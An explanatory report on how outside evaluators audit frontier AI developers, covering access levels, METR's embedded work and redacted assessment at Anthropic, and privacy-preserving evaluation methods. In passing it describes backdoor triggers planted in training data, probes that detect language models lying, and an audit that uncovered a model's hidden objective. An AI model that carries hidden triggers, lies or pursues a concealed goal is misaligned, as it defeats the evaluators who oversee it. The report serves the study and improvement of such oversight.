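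Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 2,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 200 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, but some of the model's millions of users will see it. An evaluator with AL2 access can directly read the probability the model assigns to that answer, if they know which answer to look for.

A model may also have abilities that no ordinary question brings out. Further training on a few well-chosen examples can reveal them, which gives a better idea of the worst the model could do. Some dangerous behaviour appears only after a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase that someone planted in the training data. Such a trigger would be very hard to find by asking questions alone, even with all the training data. At AL3, evaluators can look for traces of it inside the network.

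Short deadlines also limit what outside evaluators can test. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, they can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or rerun those that went wrong. If the test software breaks and nobody has time to fix it, the resulting low score looks like a lack of ability in the model.

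The paper calls AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. By January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed model, and no developer appeared to have shared more about its training data than AL1 requires. These judgements rest on public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than the paper reports.

Even AL3 access can come too late. Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well they monitor it. Apollo, which tests models for signs of deception, concludes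 that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues found that whether more access improves an audit depends on what the auditor is looking for. They simulated audits by training small neural networks, called probes, to answer three questions about other models. They varied each probe's depth of access to the model, number of queries and size, and ran every combination 64 times.

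The simplest question was whether a model that makes yes-or-no decisions treats two groups differently on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with varying amounts of bias and used probes to estimate the gap between the groups, where 1 means that one group always gets a yes and the other never does. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap depends only on the model's decisions, which an auditor can see from outside.

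The next test measured how well probes could detect a dishonest developer, who sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The probes' score was the chance that they would rate a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final yes or no scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. The average score rose by 0.08 when they could see the number behind the decision, by another 0.06 with the network's last hidden layer, and by 0.05 with its first.

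Finally, the researchers tested whether probes could detect when a large language model was lying. They used four openly available models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the last hidden layer added 0.13 to the average score, and each layer further in added 0.01 or less.

| What the probe had | Average score for detecting lies |
| --- | --- |
| 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
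| 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

A developer that wants to protect its architecture might therefore show an auditor only one layer and allow many more queries instead. However, the probes were trained on models that researchers had instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lies, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access. For some kinds, more access made the probes worse, perhaps because they had been fitted to quirks of the lies in their training data.

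The cheating test is less favorable to developers, because access to the model's internals helps an auditor most when the auditor doesn't already trust the developer. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

These experiments were small, and the models in the first two tests had only five inputs. The experiments also covered only access to the model. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer fixed a security hole or ignored a warning from its staff will need documents and interviews, which extra queries to the model cannot replace.

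Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its use of unreleased models, its computing budget and how its leaders make safety decisions. They also propose four AI assurance levels to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at its risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

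A hazard analyst at a chemical plant can't rule out deception either. She relies on the employer's documents and on OSHA's power to punish an employer that leaves something out. An AI auditor usually has no such regulator to rely on, which is a reason to want more proof from the audit itself. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo, and would benefit if developers adopted its proposals.

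Under the proposals, companies would protect secrets by controlling access to them. A company might show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public might get a redacted version or a summary. The findings would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held, which could happen within weeks if the company changed its model.

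### What METR has been able to publish

Developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts that the public never sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. METR has disclosed more about its terms than most evaluators, so readers can see how those terms have changed.

METR's Lucas Sato wrote that METR had redacted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report to OpenAI from the public version of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. He said the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions. Readers couldn't check that, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

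When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it interviewed key employees and read a draft review of the same report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. It again worked from an unredacted report when it reviewed the risks of Claude Opus 4.6.

METR has also published unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

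The *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026 was harder to arrange because it involved four competing developers. METR tested their internal models and surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI at work. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then decide what non-public evidence about itself METR could use in the public report. The companies had no editorial control over the rest.

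A company could also leave the exercise without METR announcing it. That probably made companies more willing to join, since they risked little by starting. But it makes the published results harder to interpret, because readers can't tell from the four companies in the report alone whether a fifth left, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave.

A company that can only approve which evidence is published has less power than one that can edit the conclusions, but it can still affect what readers believe. For example, if METR found that a company's monitoring missed a third of its agents' activity, the company could refuse to release the figure. METR could still write that the monitoring is poor, but other researchers couldn't check that judgment, and the company could dismiss it as an opinion.

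Cotra thinks it is too early to rely on private judgements like this, because researchers can't develop safety standards from conclusions whose evidence they haven't seen. When a financial auditor says that a company's accounts meet an established standard, readers know roughly what that means. But an AI evaluator who says that a risk is low is often using methods that other experts might reject if they saw them.

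### The promises and negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, that pledge is about hiring evaluators, not letting them publish.

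In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the discussions. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that demand.

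The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

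Anthropic's exception for new firms has some justification, since an inexperienced evaluator could misread a result or reveal a secret by accident. But rights to correct errors and redact secrets would deal with both problems. A right to approve the report also lets the company block accurate criticism. The exception could apply often, as Anthropic was in early discussions with several more organisations.

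Evaluators also face financial pressure, because a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle even if nobody edits its report. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

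METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer could withdraw both that credit and METR's access, so METR isn't fully independent.

On 14 October METR published its approach to this work, under which it may tell readers whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. The next day Anthropic announced its terms for six METR staff who would work inside the company.

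*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes those terms for Ukrainian readers. The six have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. The company can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

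These terms go well beyond the seven agreed questions that METR had at OpenAI in August. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and its examiners have legal powers.

The first results came with a broader right to redact. METR states in its assessment of AI-accelerated research, published on 5 November, that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report gives the same terms. These terms are hard to reconcile with the narrow categories of 15 October, unless the work began under an earlier agreement.

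| METR's work | What the developer could keep out of the public version | What METR could tell readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | Any non-public evidence it did not approve | METR's own conclusions |
| Embedded work under Anthropic's terms of 15 October | Information in narrow, agreed categories | Whether METR thinks the redactions are justified |
| Assessment and review of Anthropic, 5 November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

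The right to describe redactions helps readers a good deal, even when the developer can remove a lot. If an evaluator says that a conclusion rests mainly on redacted figures, readers know that they are taking the evaluator's word for it. Otherwise, they might think the evaluator had little evidence, or not realise that anything had been removed. The right also gives the developer a reason to redact less, because a report that discloses many redactions looks bad.

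In November OpenAI also reached agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Having several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly reviewer, and different evaluators may notice different things. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) relays a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If each evaluator signs different terms and uses different methods, outsiders will struggle to compare their findings.

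### Why developers want control

Developers mainly fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, perhaps without meaning to, and that someone will hack the evaluators. An evaluator who has seen why a training method failed at Anthropic can't forget it while advising OpenAI, and even a puzzled look at the wrong moment could give OpenAI's engineers a hint.

Some evidence supports the fear of hacking. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes no one obtained sensitive information in either incident. It still called both near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

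A developer could fairly conclude that a small non-profit is an easier target than the developer itself. It could also give METR credit for publishing the incidents, because an evaluator that admits its near misses is easier to trust than one that reports none. Evaluators might stop admitting near misses if developers responded by cutting their access.

METR takes strict precautions for an organisation of its size. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know its abilities or which company made it. Even among themselves, they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Staff also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because an outsider could work out from a few such answers which models it can access.

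These precautions can keep the people who know most about unreleased models from correcting false public claims about them. METR's staff, for example, may not comment on a developer based on non-public information, except in official publications. They can point out that a company's safety framework lacks something, but they should avoid saying that no company has a model able to do some task.

When evaluators are embedded in a company, the main worry shifts from hackers stealing its secrets to evaluators leaving with them. METR's staff at Anthropic use the company's laptops, so they don't need to keep its secrets on METR's servers, where a hacker might find them. But they hear far more than they would through a remote connection, and they will remember some of it after they leave.

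The companies' proposed safeguards go beyond paragraph (p)(2), which lets a chemical company require a confidentiality agreement. It does not provide for staff to watch the analyst work or for a ban on working for a competitor, and hazard consultants often serve several companies in one industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. This would protect secrets and discourage evaluators from going easy on a company they hope to join.

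A ban on individuals working inside two developers at once seems reasonable. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could assign a separate team to each. Extending the ban to whole organisations would do more harm, because few groups can do this work, and one that has seen several developers can tell when a company's safeguards are unusually weak. The *Frontier Risk Report* would have been impossible under an organisation-wide ban.

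The safeguards in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* fit more easily with the chemical rule. They include accounts that close automatically, records of which files an evaluator opened, and access limited to what each evaluator's role requires. A chemical company can likewise give an analyst only the information needed for the analysis. None of these measures requires the developer to read the evaluator's report before publication.

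Paragraph (p) doesn't mention publication. A hazard analyst writes for the employer, but the plant's employees can ask to read the analysis and OSHA can inspect it. An AI evaluator's public report often has to serve all three audiences, so control over its wording matters more than it would at a chemical plant. A confidentiality agreement modelled on (p)(2) would stop the evaluator from revealing a training method, but unless the contract says otherwise, the developer could also try to use it to suppress the conclusion that the method is dangerous.

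Once the analyst has signed the agreement, the chemical company must in return give her the necessary information. It can't withhold the recipe because it disliked what she wrote last time. An AI developer that dislikes a report can offer less access for the next one or choose another evaluator.

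## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic and the redacted evidence

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to study how much AI speeds up the company's own research, then redacted most of what METR found most useful. If AI systems help to build better ones, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test it and prepare safeguards. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. A month later, Anthropic refused to show the full version to a committee of the British Parliament. Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions, so the dispute is almost entirely about who may see the evidence.

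### What METR saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

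The data also covered unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) singles out one especially useful fact, the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Even models that Anthropic never released have such a date, so METR could put them on the same timeline as the public ones, whereas someone tracking only product launches would miss them.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on the question, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. The result would have helped outsiders judge whether safety work was keeping up with the faster pace.

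METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Both problems matter mainly because readers cannot check the evidence for themselves.

### What METR concluded

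Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. A well-specified task has clear instructions and an answer that someone can grade.

Most of the evidence that readers can follow comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

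| How METR made the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The alternative analyses assume different distributions of task difficulty, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. A reader with only the index could therefore believe that progress had hardly sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

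METR gave two possible reasons why the figure was lower with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

Mowshowitz points out that, based on the released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The argument is harder to make when the unreleased internal models are included.

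METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

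Staff gave METR different accounts. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these estimates little weight, since an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

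METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had to leave out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

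The redactions make one of METR's most worrying findings hard to evaluate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so an economist who expects a shortage of computing power to slow progress can't tell how METR dealt with that possibility.

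METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another expert who saw the same evidence might well have reached a different conclusion, so readers lose more by taking METR's word for it than they would if the missing evidence were one clear number. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

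Contract terms alone don't explain the redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, was covered by older terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But that review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and concerned a less commercially valuable subject, and evaluators who see more secrets will usually have more to leave out.

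### The public and private versions of the August report

METR was able to tell readers something important about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

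The private version, which METR read for its companion review, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

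Anthropic's public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company leaned towards a lower figure. But someone who read only that statement could easily have assumed a figure of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. Informed outsiders expected much less than 2; according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

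The figure of 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling over the pace before AI assistance as a warning sign. METR thought Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed this early-warning threshold. METR's Cotra, speaking for herself, thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

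Trade secrecy is a poor reason for the difference between the two versions. A rival would learn almost nothing more of use from "roughly two" than from "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic could also have redacted the comparison from METR's review, but let METR publish it. Because an outsider read the private version under an agreement, the public learned how uncertain Anthropic had been, which is a good argument for controlled disclosure.

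### The request from Parliament

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wanted the full assessment, had just finished an inquiry into AI safety. On 18 November it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified gaps including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and the need for independent verification of safety claims.

On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Byrne asked for the complete assessment by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

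White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declining to provide either the full assessment or the missing information. White wrote that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

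White gave the same two reasons for all the redactions. The EPA would probably not accept so little explanation from a chemical company. Explaining a redaction in public can reveal the secret, but Anthropic could have given the committee its full reasons in confidence, as chemical companies do with the EPA.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that this did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. As of 5 December, the new deadline had not passed.

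The committee's formal powers come mainly from the House of Commons' Standing Order 152, which allows departmental committees to send for people, papers and records. Byrne's reply did not invoke these powers. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Rivals, confidential readers and scientists

Anthropic's fear about rivals is easy to understand. If the redacted estimates showed that AI tools had tripled the pace of one stage of training but barely sped up another, a competitor could immediately move its staff and compute to the first stage, without stealing any code. Anthropic would lose part of its lead, and everyone would have less time to prepare. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details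 could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This is a real safety reason, but it also serves the company's interest in protecting its lead. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers. The reason is most convincing for details of methods and bottlenecks, because a broad estimate of how much faster the next model might arrive would give a rival less to copy.

The argument is much weaker against Byrne's second request. The committee doesn't train AI models, so letting it read the assessment would help competitors only if the contents leaked. A leak is possible, because the committee has eleven members, plus staff, and a foreign intelligence service could find their email easier to break into than Anthropic's systems. MPs also can't be sued for what they say in Parliament, which would limit the force of a confidentiality agreement.

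White mentioned none of these problems in the letter. Anthropic could reduce most of them by letting members read a paper copy in a supervised room. The members would probably still need an expert to explain the training metrics. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety, could perhaps read the assessment and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

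In September 2026, six weeks before METR published the assessment, Cotra argued that investigators should practise "evidence transparency", publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust them to judge difficult scientific questions correctly. No confidential reading of the evidence could fully provide this transparency.

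Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than employees do from going faster, could help set standards. And everyone could judge whether an evaluator investigated well or was too friendly to the company, which is very hard when the evaluator publishes only its verdict.

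In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative response. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. Someone with access to the redacted material might find similar mistakes in METR's November assessment, but almost nobody outside METR and Anthropic can look for them.

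Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR didn't publish the prompts or code it used in the Hugging Face investigation, for example, but she believes a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment are much less able to interpret it.

However, her first benefit is harder to claim for this evidence, because competitors would learn from it how to speed up their research rather than how to make it safer. The case for redaction is therefore stronger for a study of acceleration than for one of safeguards, but redaction does not help outsiders judge whether METR got the answer right.

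A small panel of independent scientists, bound to confidentiality, could check METR's reasoning and publish a view on it. This would fall short of what Cotra wants, because everyone else would have to trust the panel. Still, two groups with different methods and incentives are less likely to make the same mistake. Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted material after a fixed period, once rivals had less use for it. White gave an assurance that Anthropic will keep assessing the trade-off, but did not give a date.

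### What paragraph (p) would have required

An AI version of paragraph (p) would have changed METR's access more than it would have changed the published report. Anthropic brought METR in to assess a possible danger, so under (p)(1) METR would have counted as something like a member of the hazard-analysis team. Anthropic would have had to share the secrets METR needed, which it largely did voluntarily.

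The rule would have mattered most for information that Anthropic withheld. If METR had needed to know how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, Anthropic could not have refused because the answer was a trade secret. But Anthropic would have been the first to judge what was necessary, and it might still have argued that METR could estimate the speed of research without that information.

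Anthropic's employees might have gained more than the public. Under an equivalent of paragraphs (c)(3) and (p)(3), staff outside the project could have read METR's full analysis, using a request procedure to see any trade secrets in it. They might have had something useful to add, since Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

But the rule does not require publication, so it would not have prevented any of the redactions in the public version. It would not have helped Byrne either, because a parliamentary committee has none of the six safety functions in (p)(1) and doesn't represent the company's employees. OSHA's inspectors aren't on the list either, but they have their own legal powers and are legally bound to secrecy. Anthropic would have less reason to refuse if whoever read the assessment for Parliament had a similar duty of secrecy.

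## Technical ways to test a model without revealing it

An evaluator who only wants to know how a model behaves can sometimes find out without seeing any secrets. A computer can put the evaluator's questions to the model, mark the answers and report the score without anyone having to look at the weights. MPs, by contrast, can't check METR's redacted figures without reading them.

The evaluator usually has secrets too, such as its test questions. Google DeepMind (2026) accepts that nobody can fully trust a model's score if the model has already seen the questions. Someone could also use questions about weapons or hacking to cause harm.

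Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. The model's owner, M, has private information P<sub>M</sub> and needs information R<sub>M</sub> from the evaluator. The evaluator, E, has private information P<sub>E</sub> and needs R<sub>E</sub> from the owner. They have a *mutual privacy problem* if each needs something that the other wants to hide:

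P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

For example, the evaluator may want to know the model's architecture to explain odd behaviour, while the developer may want to see the test questions to check that they are fair. Assurances count as information too. An evaluator may need to know that the public gets the same model it tested, because a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one.

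Bucknall and colleagues found that existing methods protected evaluators' secrets particularly badly. They cite OpenAI's o3 model, which was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. The organisers withheld their most secret questions because OpenAI would have run the model on its own servers and could have recorded the questions.

### Access through an interface or a terminal

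The simplest method is *structured access*, in which the developer keeps the model on its own machines and lets the evaluator do certain things with it, through a custom interface or on a terminal in the developer's offices. An interface might let the evaluator train the model further and query the resulting version, but not download it.

Meta's experience shows why a developer might prefer this to handing out copies. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the whole model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

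OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data without seeing it, tried a form of structured access with the French video site Dailymotion in 2023. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how it worked. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data in the same format. With it, the researchers wrote a program that tested whether the site favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion read the program, approved it and ran it on the real data. The researchers learned that the site did not disproportionately promote such videos without ever seeing the real data.

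This suited Dailymotion's researchers because they didn't need to keep anything secret from the company. An evaluator with secret test questions would have to type them into the developer's system. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping them, but the evaluator can't easily check that it complies. On-site terminals have the same weakness and are also hard to offer to many evaluators.

### The secure enclave trial

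A *secure enclave* is a sealed area of a processor where a program can work on data that stays encrypted to everyone outside, including the computer's owner. In 2024 OpenMined tested one with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used public material in place of real secrets: OpenAI's old GPT-2 model and five rows from a set of biology questions.

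| What went into the test | Who supplied it | Who could see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Biology questions | The institute | The institute |
| Model architecture | Anthropic | Both |
| Evaluation program | The institute | Both |
| Results | The enclave | The researcher who started the run |

The enclave was on a Microsoft cloud computer with an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. The test had five steps:

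1. **Practice material.** Each side posted a fake version of its secret, in the same format as the real one.
2. **Program.** A researcher used the fakes to write the evaluation program, with rules on what it could read and who would get the results.
3. **Approval.** Both sides read the program and the rules, and signed them.
4. **Attestation.** A key built into the hardware signed a record of the software in the enclave, from the start-up code to the evaluation program. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the signatures.
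5. **Run.** Both sides sent their real files over encrypted connections. The program ran, the researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down and erased what was left.

Approval matters as much as the encryption because an enclave will run any program both sides have signed, even one that prints out the weights. Attestation then shows that nobody has swapped the approved program for another. Both sides have to trust the hardware and whoever checks the signatures, but they don't have to trust the cloud company with their files.

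Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the program and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. (Beers and Toner say only that the run took "under two hours".) The enclave slows a chip by less than 5 per cent, so most of the delay came from people reaching an agreement.

The trial left several problems unsolved. The largest models run on many chips, and the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture. This did no harm because the architecture was already public, but a developer would want to hide the design of a new model. Participants found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

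Trask and colleagues list leaks between chips as a problem that still needs research. Beers and Toner therefore seem to have been too optimistic when they wrote that the basic research problems had been solved and that larger models would need only engineering.

### A test with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind in which both sides had real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that makes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context, according to *Double Blind Evals*.

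OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an evaluation in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. A developer normally sees everything its model writes. In this evaluation, Google DeepMind would learn what had gone wrong only if the evaluators told it, so they could describe a weakness without revealing the prompts that exposed it.

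The test showed that a developer's lawyers and security staff can accept such an arrangement for a commercial model. It didn't settle whether the method works for the largest models, because Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from an older Gemini generation. The enclave also ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip to keep their prompts from Google. Enclaves are designed for this situation, but people have broken into earlier ones, for example by deliberately causing hardware faults.

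### Proving which model gave an answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about it. Suppose a tiny model has two secret weights, 2 and 5. It multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 5, then adds the results. The developer can prove that an answer came from these weights without revealing them:

1. **Commit.** The developer picks two random numbers, 3 and 1, to mask the weights. For each weight it calculates 2<sup>weight</sup> × 3<sup>mask</sup>, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder. The first weight gives 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>3</sup> = 108, which leaves 16. The second gives 2<sup>5</sup> × 3<sup>1</sup> = 96, which leaves 4.
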